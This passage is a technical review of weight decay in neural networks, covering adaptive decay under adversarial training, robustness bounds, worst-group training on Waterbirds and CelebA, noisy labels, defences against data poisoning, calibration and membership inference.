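A ResNet-18 trained with AdamW reached 42.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.5% for one trained with gradient descent with momentum. Too little weight decay may be one reason for AdamW's lower accuracy. Its learning rate was 0.0001, so if λ stayed at 0.0005, AdamW would have shrunk an unused weight by only about 0.2% during the first 100 epochs, while gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would have shrunk it by about 86%.

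### Adaptive weight decay

One can let λ change during training instead of searching for one good value. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) first trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with many constant values of λ. Small values led to robust overfitting, and large values kept the network from fitting its training data. Even with the best value, 0.00089, the robust loss on held-out images rose late in training.

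Their method resets λ at every training step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the perturbed pictures, without the penalty.
2. Divide the length of this gradient by the length of the weight vector, and multiply by a constant c.
3. To smooth out jumps, add nine tenths of this number to one tenth of the previous smoothed value.
4. Use the result as λ in an ordinary weight-decay step.

Leaving out the smoothing, the formula is

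λ = c · ||∇loss|| / ||w||.

The engineer chooses c instead of λ. Suppose c is 0.022, the weight vector has length 10 and the gradient has length 0.5. Then λ is 0.0011. If the gradient's length later falls to 0.1, λ falls to 0.00022. The pull of the penalty, λ||w||, is always 2.2% of the gradient's length, so neither can dominate the other. Rögnvaldsson used nearly the same ratio in 1998, but to choose a fixed λ.

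Ghiasi and colleagues compared the method with the best constant λ on six image datasets. They tried up to twice as many values of λ as of c, and used early stopping for both methods.

| Dataset | AutoAttack accuracy, constant λ | Adaptive λ | Weight norm, constant λ | Adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.19% | 50.03% | 35.6 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.53% | 27.15% | 51.3 | 13.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16.73% | 19.74% | 25.6 | 15.0 |
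| House numbers | 44.16% | 47.10% | 102.1 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 78.73% | 79.24% | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Flowers | 32.35% | 39.22% | 19.9 | 13.9 |

Clean accuracy also rose on every dataset except Flowers, where it fell by 0.6 points. (The paper's text gives the CIFAR-100 gain as 5.08 points, but the accuracies it lists differ by 4.62.)

However, the baseline on CIFAR-10 is rather low. Pang and colleagues' somewhat deeper network, a WRN-34-10, reached 52.19% with a constant λ of 0.0005, beating the adaptive result. Ghiasi and colleagues also held out a tenth of the training images and lowered the learning rate gradually. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, gradual reductions gave worse results than sudden ones. Adaptive decay may partly make up for such choices, so its advantage could be smaller in a better-tuned setup.

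Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the smaller weights contribute to the better results. But their Wide ResNets have normalisation layers, which cancel the effect of most weights' size. They also point out that the adaptive network on CIFAR-10 scores better on the constant-λ objective than the network trained to minimise it, 0.08 against 0.58. The penalty makes up 0.56 of the constant-λ network's 0.58, and shrinking the weights in its normalised layers after training would remove most of that penalty without changing any predictions. The adaptive network's lower total is therefore weak evidence that it has learned the better function.

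Adaptive decay may also help partly by keeping the effective learning rate high. With a constant λ, normalised weights end up turning by about √(2ηλ) radians per step, which is 0.013 for η = 0.1 and λ = 0.00089. The same calculation with the adaptive formula gives 2c, or 0.044 for c = 0.022, whatever the learning rate. This calculation treats the weights as a single vector and ignores momentum, but it is consistent with Ghiasi and colleagues' observation that their method is less sensitive to the learning rate. Training a network with constant decay at the same turning speed would test this explanation.

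Ghiasi and colleagues also tested adaptive decay on wrong labels, using ordinary rather than adversarial training. They randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-100 training labels and trained a ResNet34, comparing a constant and an adaptive setting that both gave about 70% accuracy with correct labels. With the wrong labels, the adaptive setting was about 4 points more accurate on correctly labelled test pictures. On CIFAR-10 the advantage was about 2 points. They attribute this to mislabelled pictures producing large gradients late in training, which raise λ just when the network would otherwise start to memorise those pictures. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

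### Why adversarial training needs larger weights

Adversarial training seems to need large weights, which weight decay penalizes. Suppose two examples from different classes are a distance of 1 apart, and the network's score has to change from −1 at one to 1 at the other. A slope of 2 is enough. If the score must also stay constant within a radius of 0.3 around each example, it has to change over the remaining distance of 0.4, which takes a slope of 5. For a given architecture, steeper changes generally require larger weights.

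In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured weight size in VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by multiplying the Frobenius norms of each network's layers and dividing by its margin. This measure was consistently larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. They suspect that networks with small weights can't fit the perturbed examples, but say that confirming this would take much larger experiments.

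They also prove a bound that connects these norms to robust overfitting. Rademacher complexity measures how well the networks in a given class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the training inputs. The adversarial version uses each network's loss under the worst perturbation. It limits the robust generalisation gap, which is the difference between the loss under attack on new data and on the training data. For networks with ℓ layers of width at most h, inputs of size at most B and n examples, it is at most

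(B + ε) · h · √(ℓ log ℓ) · M₁M₂…M_ℓ / √n

leaving out constants, where M₁ to M_ℓ are limits on the Frobenius norms of the layers. This form of the bound is for two classes and ℓ2 perturbations. An ℓ∞ limit adds a factor that grows with the number of inputs, and with more than two classes one also divides by the margin.

Earlier proofs for deep networks didn't carry over to adversarial training because the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so the worst-case input can differ between two networks. Xiao and colleagues compare the networks at a single input. Suppose network A has a worst-case loss of 3, reached at the perturbed input x′, and network B has a worst-case loss of 2. B's loss at x′ can't exceed 2, so the two losses at x′ differ by at least 1. The difference between two networks' worst-case losses is therefore never larger than the difference between their losses at some shared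 input, which ordinary methods can bound.

The bound suggests that weight decay should reduce robust overfitting by limiting the norms. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, stronger decay reduced the norms and improved generalisation, but it also worsened the fit to the training data. At λ = 0.01, training failed completely. Robust accuracy was highest at λ = 0.0005, as in Pang and colleagues' comparison.

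The formula doesn't explain the size of the gap. For a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, ordinary training left a gap of 10.5 points between test and training error on clean images. Adversarial training raised this to 26.3 points, and the gap in robust error was 58.9 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the wider clean gap to larger weights, and the even wider robust gap to the part of the bound that contains ε. But if brightness runs from 0 to 1, B is 1 and an ε of 8/255 raises B + ε by only 3%, which can't explain why the robust gap is more than twice the clean one. Their bounds for these networks also exceed a billion, which they acknowledge as the main limitation. The theory therefore supports the direction of the effect but not any particular value of λ.

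### Perturbing the weights during training

Perturbing the weights as well as the inputs also reduces robust overfitting. Dongxian Wu and colleagues proposed this method, called adversarial weight perturbation, in 2020. Each training step finds perturbed pictures as usual, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on those pictures. It computes the gradient at the moved weights and uses it to update the original ones. Training therefore favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

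This method penalises the sharpness of the loss instead of the size of the weights. At a minimum, moving the weights by 0.1 in the most curved direction raises the loss by 0.5 if the sharpness is 100 and by 0.05 if it is 10. The method limits each layer's perturbation to a fixed fraction of the norm of that layer's weights, because training could otherwise make the perturbation harmless in a network with normalisation layers by enlarging the weights.

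Ghiasi and colleagues tested a related optimiser, ASAM, which also moves the weights towards higher loss before each update. On CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet, they report:

| Weight decay | Weight perturbation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, λ = 0.0005 | none | 60.15% | 22.53% |
| Constant, λ = 0.0005 | ASAM | 58.09% | 22.55% |
| Constant, λ = 0.00281 | ASAM | 62.24% | 26.38% |
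| Adaptive | none | 61.39% | 27.15% |
| Adaptive | ASAM | 63.93% | 29.54% |

With λ unchanged, ASAM made no difference to robust accuracy. Retuning λ for ASAM raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points, so a comparison at the old λ would have made weight perturbation look useless. Adaptive decay and ASAM together did better than either alone. The runs with ASAM lasted 100 epochs and the others 200, so the table doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the perturbation.

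A comparison with adversarial weight perturbation itself is less informative. On CIFAR-10, Ghiasi and colleagues list an AutoAttack accuracy of 48.5% for plain adversarial training, 53.1% for adversarial weight perturbation, and 54.0% for adaptive decay with ASAM. They took the first two figures from another paper with its own settings, and ASAM also perturbs the weights. They list a clean accuracy of 57.6% for adversarial weight perturbation, which is probably a misprint because every other method in the comparison is between 84% and 90%.

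### What the most robust networks use

Strong training recipes routinely include weight decay, but the largest improvements have come from other methods. When Ghiasi and colleagues wrote their paper, the best published accuracy under AutoAttack for a Wide ResNet of their size on CIFAR-100, without extra training images, was 29.8%. Rebuffi and colleagues had reached it in 2021 by combining TRADES with weight averaging and CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Adaptive decay with ASAM came within 0.3 percentage points of this, with a quarter as many epochs and simpler image augmentation.

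Extra training data has helped more than weight decay. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, adding 500,000 pictures labelled by another network lowered the best robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%, while the best L2 penalty lowered it only to 46.4%. According to Xiao and colleagues, methods from 2020 and 2021 brought robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 60% on test pictures and 80% on training pictures, so considerable overfitting remained. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% on test pictures under AutoAttack, using larger networks and many more training pictures from image generators.

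## Does a weight penalty help against other failures?

A weight penalty can help against several failures that clean error and robust error don't measure, but rarely alone. A strong penalty can prevent a network from fitting all of its training examples, and the rest of the training procedure then determines which ones it gets wrong. The penalty helps if those examples are mislabelled, but does harm if they belong to a small minority.

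### Rare groups

A network can be accurate on average and still do badly on a small group of inputs, often because it relies on a shortcut that works for most of the others. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A network can do well on these pictures by using only the background, but it will then misclassify waterbirds on land, which appear in 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. Their other image task is recognising blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training pictures show blond men.

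Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which 56 pictures out of 4,795 count for about 1%. Worst-group training, which Sagawa and colleagues call group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over w: max over groups g of (average loss on group g).

The method gives each group a share of the influence on training and keeps raising the shares of groups with high losses. Suppose four groups start with 25% each, and one has a loss of 2 while the others each have a loss of 0.1. One round of adjustment with a step size of 0.5 raises the high-loss group's share to 46%. The method requires a group label for every training example, but not for new inputs.

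Worst-group training has little advantage over average training once a network fits every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the same network is nearly optimal for both objectives. It may have memorised the 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognise new ones, and neither training loss would reveal this.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore raised the L2 penalty until the network could no longer fit everything. They used a ResNet50 and a penalty of λ||w||², increasing λ from the standard 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The test accuracies were:

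| Loss minimised | L2 penalty | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Average | strong | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Worst group | standard | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Worst group | strong | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

With ordinary training, the strong penalty lowered accuracy on the worst group. When a network can't fit every training example, minimizing the average loss tends to put the errors in the smallest group, where they add least to the total. Misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land lowers average training accuracy by only 1.2 points. On CelebA, average test accuracy rose by a point while the worst group's accuracy fell, so an engineer tuning λ on average accuracy would have chosen the setting that was worse for blond men.

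With worst-group training, the strong penalty more than doubled the worst group's accuracy on CelebA and lowered the average by 1.2 points. On Waterbirds it added less, because worst-group training with the standard penalty had already raised the worst group from 60.0% to 76.9%. (Sagawa and colleagues write that worst-group training brought no improvement without stronger regularisation, which is true of their CelebA figures but not of these.)

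The increase in λ, ten thousandfold for Waterbirds, overstates the change. ResNet50 has normalisation layers, and Sagawa and colleagues had to lower the learning rate to keep training stable with the strong penalty. The shrinkage per step, which depends on ηλ, therefore rose only 100-fold on both datasets. The lower learning rate may also have affected the results.

On image tasks, early stopping worked about as well as the penalty. Worst-group training for a single epoch, with the standard λ, reached 86.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 88.3% on that of CelebA, though average accuracy was two to three points lower than with the strong penalty. Only early stopping helped on a language task, in which a model called BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With seven values of λ from 0.01 to 10, accuracy on the worst group was about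 the same as or lower than with no penalty, while stopping after three epochs raised it from 66.4% to 77.7%. The improvement seems to come from keeping the network from fitting every example, and a weight penalty is one way to do that in image networks.

A single λ also applies the same penalty to every group, although small groups overfit more. With worst-group training and the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training focuses more on the small group. The correction raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

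Two practical difficulties remain. Engineers may not know which groups matter. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the true groups in CelebA with 64 groups based on related or irrelevant attributes, such as lipstick and glasses, accuracy on the worst of the original groups fell from 86.7% to 78.9%. Engineers also need enough held-out examples from the rare group to choose λ. Sagawa and colleagues used a balanced validation set for Waterbirds, but a random one would have contained only about a dozen waterbirds on land.

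### Wrong labels

Networks with the usual amount of weight decay can still memorise random labels, as Zhang and colleagues found, so a penalty doesn't automatically protect against labelling mistakes. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, study a penalty on the distance between the weights and their random starting values, w₀:

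loss(w) + (λ²/2)||w − w₀||²

where the loss is half the sum of squared errors. The penalty strength is λ² here, so their λ of 4 is a strength of 16 in the notation of Krogh and Hertz.

Their theory covers very wide networks, in which each weight moves so little during training that the output is almost linear in the change:

f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · (w − w₀),

with the gradient taken at the starting weights and the initial output close to zero. Training with the distance penalty is then ridge regression, with ∇f(x) as the inputs and w − w₀ as the weights. The result depends only on how similar the training pictures are, measured by the product ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) for each pair.

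Suppose ten training pictures are nearly identical. Nine have the correct label, 1, and the tenth is wrongly labeled −1. The similarity is 1 between any two different pictures and 1.1 between a picture and itself. The labels average 0.8, and the network can fit that average using what all ten pictures have in common, a direction with strength 10.1. To fit the wrong label too, it must use the small differences between the pictures, which have a strength of only 0.1. As in ordinary ridge regression, the penalty multiplies the fitted average by 10.1/(10.1 + λ²) and the fitted deviation from that average by 0.1/(0.1 + λ²).

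Without a penalty, the network outputs −1 for the mislabelled picture, which matches its false label. With λ² = 1, the average part is 0.73 and the deviation shrinks from −1.8 to −0.16, so the output is 0.56 and the network gives the correct class. The network still gives the wrong class unless λ² exceeds about 0.13. A much stronger penalty could also erase real differences between similar pictures.

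No λ would help if six of the ten labels were wrong, because the average would then point to the wrong class. Hu and colleagues' guarantee for two classes accordingly requires that fewer than half the labels be wrong. They bound the error on correctly labelled new examples by a sum of terms. One grows with λ and with how hard the true labels are to fit. The main term for the label noise is proportional to

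√p / (λ(1 − 2p)),

where p is the share of wrong labels. For a given λ, it is nine times larger with 45% wrong labels than with 20%.

Hu and colleagues tested the distance penalty on two-class tasks, telling 5s from 8s and aeroplanes from cars. The penalty gave lower test error than training without one, and about the same error as stopping training at the best moment. Unlike early stopping, it doesn't require the engineer to find that moment, because accuracy on held-out pictures hardly declined with further training.

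Hu and colleagues report results on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 only for a related method, which gives each training example its own adjustable number to absorb a wrong label and discards these numbers after training. This method is equivalent to the distance penalty in very wide networks. With 40% of the labels wrong, a ResNet-34 trained this way on squared error reached 88.9% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for early stopping. With 60% wrong, the figures were 83.9% and 78.7%. But the theory probably doesn't cover a ResNet-34, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, so these results don't show how well the distance penalty itself would work.

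They also don't carry over to ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. In a very wide network, the starting weights determine which pictures count as similar, so shrinking them would change the features that the theory relies on. A preliminary test by Ghiasi and colleagues gives more direct evidence for weight decay. Adapting λ during training gained 2 to 4 points over keeping it constant.

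### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, someone adds examples to the training data to damage the model. An attacker can choose examples whose effects add up, whereas random labelling mistakes partly cancel out. A weight penalty helps by limiting how far any one example can move the weights.

Linear regression shows how large this effect can be. With an average loss over n examples, changing the target of one example by Δ shifts the weight along a direction with variance h by

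xΔ/(n(h + λ)),

where x is that example's input in the direction. Take 100 examples, x = 1 and Δ = 10. Where the inputs vary widely (h = 10), the weight shifts by only 0.01 even without a penalty. Where they hardly vary (h = 0.1), it shifts by 1 without a penalty and by 0.09 with λ = 1. The penalty gives most protection in the directions where the honest data say least, which are also the easiest for an attacker to exploit.

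The right λ depends on how much of the data is bad. Krogh and Hertz's best penalty was stronger for noisier targets, so a λ chosen on clean data will tend to be too weak for poisoned data. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, tested this on three two-class classification tasks, such as telling trousers from pullovers, with 5,000 training examples each. A worst-case attacker, who knew everything about the system, controlled up to 35% of those examples. The defender also had 500 or 1,000 trusted examples, depending on the task, and could choose the λ that gave the lowest loss on them.

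For logistic regression, the ways of setting λ compared as follows:

| How the defender sets λ | Error without an attack | Error under heavy poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | low | rises sharply |
| Cross-validation on clean data | low | rises sharply |
| Very large constant | higher, from underfitting | rises moderately |
| Tuning on the trusted examples | low | rises moderately |

The tuned λ increased with the amount of poison and then levelled off. L1 and L2 penalties gave similar protection. The penalty helped networks with two hidden layers more than it helped logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the greater freedom a flexible model gives an attacker. When they gave each layer its own λ, the values for the later layers rose fastest, but a single λ for the whole network gave almost the same test error.

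These results help explain why Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found in 2015 that linear classifiers were very vulnerable to poisoning even with L1 or L2 penalties. They kept λ constant however much poison they added. Tuning λ on a trusted set also avoids a problem with cross-validation on the poisoned data, where poisoned examples count towards each candidate value's score and so favour models that fit them.

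With a tuned λ, a larger trusted set lowered test error on photographs but raised it on the digits and the clothing. The error can rise because the assumed attacker also knows the trusted examples and can use them to plan a more general attack. If the defender can keep them secret, a larger set should be more useful than it was in these experiments.

The attacks in this study all aimed to raise the overall error. An attacker may instead try to get one particular input misclassified or to plant a hidden trigger, and either attack can succeed while the model's overall error stays low. A penalty may also interfere with other defences. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite a finding by Koh and colleagues that raising λ can weaken outlier detectors, which try to remove suspicious training examples. The largest network in the study had only 198,785 weights, so it is uncertain how well the approach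 works on networks of modern size.

### Overconfidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class. The classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters when people or other systems act on the confidence, such as when a hospital sends a scan to a doctor because the classifier's confidence is low.

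In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the test predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 80%, and the other 40 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 55%. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

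D'Angelo and colleagues described how a network's scores keep growing after it classifies every training picture correctly. This growth also raises the network's confidence, which is justified on the training pictures but not on new ones, where it still makes mistakes. Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose, which means the network was overfitting in its probabilities even as its answers improved.

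Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet with different amounts of weight decay. Too little or too much decay raised the classification error, but calibration kept improving as decay increased well beyond the value that was best for accuracy. Choosing the amount of decay for accuracy therefore left the network more overconfident than it needed to be. The researchers say they can't claim that weight decay, depth or any other single factor causes miscalibration.

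However, calibration alone is a bad guide to λ. An extreme penalty would push all the scores towards zero, and the network would give each of the 100 classes a probability of 1%. It would be perfectly calibrated, since it would be right 1% of the time, but no better than random guessing.

Temperature scaling is usually a better remedy because it doesn't change accuracy. After training, the engineer divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out examples. With two classes and a margin of 4, confidence is 98%. A temperature of 2 halves the margin and lowers confidence to 88%, without changing the answer. Guo and colleagues found this surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

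An engineer can then choose λ for accuracy and correct the confidence afterwards. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) supports this approach in a theoretical setting. After temperature scaling, calibration was very similar whether λ minimised the validation loss or the classification error, and the λ chosen by classification error also gave the lowest test error. But the correction depends on the quality of the held-out data, as *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (2020) points out, and those examples can't be used for training.

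Guo and colleagues' broader warning about modern networks is now dated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the calibration of some newer model families worsens so slowly when the inputs change that their loss of accuracy probably matters more. These families differ from older ones in much more than weight decay, so we can't tell from this comparison whether more decay would still improve their calibration.

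Language models trained on each text only once hardly overfit, so they should be less prone to this kind of overconfidence. Overconfidence could return when training repeats a small collection many times, and the stronger weight decay that suits repeated data might then also improve calibration. This is a prediction from the mechanism, and an experiment would have to confirm it.

### Leaked training data

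A trained network can reveal which examples it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has an example, such as a patient's scan, and tries to work out whether it was in the training set. If the training set consisted of patients with a particular disease, learning that the scan was in it reveals the patient's diagnosis.

Overfitting makes it easier to tell whether an example was in the training set. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that it was whenever the network classifies it correctly. Suppose the network is right on 100% of its training examples and 80% of others, and half the examples the attacker tests are training examples. The attacker is then right 60% of the time. If a penalty lowered training accuracy to 90% without changing test accuracy, the attacker would be right 55% of the time. A penalty gives no such protection if the network still fits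 every training example.

Stronger attacks use more than the network's answers. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *ImpMIA*, assume that the attacker has the network's weights, as anyone does when a developer publishes them. Their attack exploits a relation that an L2 penalty makes easy to see. At the end of training, the pull of the penalty balances the gradient of the average loss over the n training examples, so

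w = −(1/(nλ)) Σ ∇lossᵢ.

The trained weights are therefore a sum of gradients, one from each training example, and a picture outside the training set contributes nothing. The attack computes a gradient for every candidate and looks for the combination that best reproduces the weights. Candidates with large coefficients are probably training examples. (It uses gradients of the margin instead of the loss, which in a two-class network changes only the coefficients.)

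A weight penalty could thus work in both directions, by reducing memorisation and by making this relation hold more exactly. Theory predicts a similar relation without a penalty for some networks, but suggests that others need weight decay. Golbari and colleagues tested the attack on networks trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with and without it:

| Weight decay | AUC | Training pictures found, 0.01% false alarms | Training pictures found, no false alarms |
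|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 2.93% | 1.62% |
| λ = 0.0001 | 0.81 | 2.76% | 1.41% |

The AUC is the probability that a random training picture gets a higher score than a random picture from outside the training set, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was the same with and without weight decay. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack identified about 730 of the 25,000 training pictures (2.9%) without weight decay and 690 (2.8%) with it. Golbari and colleagues note that this small decrease fits the idea that regularisation suppresses memorisation. But changing how the attack filters its candidates had a larger effect on the share identified, raising it from 2.28% to 2.76%, so the decrease is too small to count as protection.

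The experiment tests only one mild setting, the standard λ for such networks. A penalty strong enough to leave some training examples unfitted might reduce the leak considerably, but with some loss of accuracy. The result is also weak evidence about language models that reproduce passages from their training text. An attacker who extracts such passages gains information he didn't have, whereas membership inference only confirms a guess that an example he already has was in the training set.

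### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for rare groups. A strong L2 penalty made a large difference on two image tasks, provided that training also targeted the worst group, but it did not help on the language task. The evidence is mixed for wrong labels, poisoning and overconfidence. The distance penalty has good theoretical support but has been tested only in small experiments. Tuning λ on trusted data helped against poisoning in small two-class models, and the calibration result comes from 2017 image networks. For leaked training data, the evidence is too thin to justify relying on ordinary weight decay to keep a training set private.
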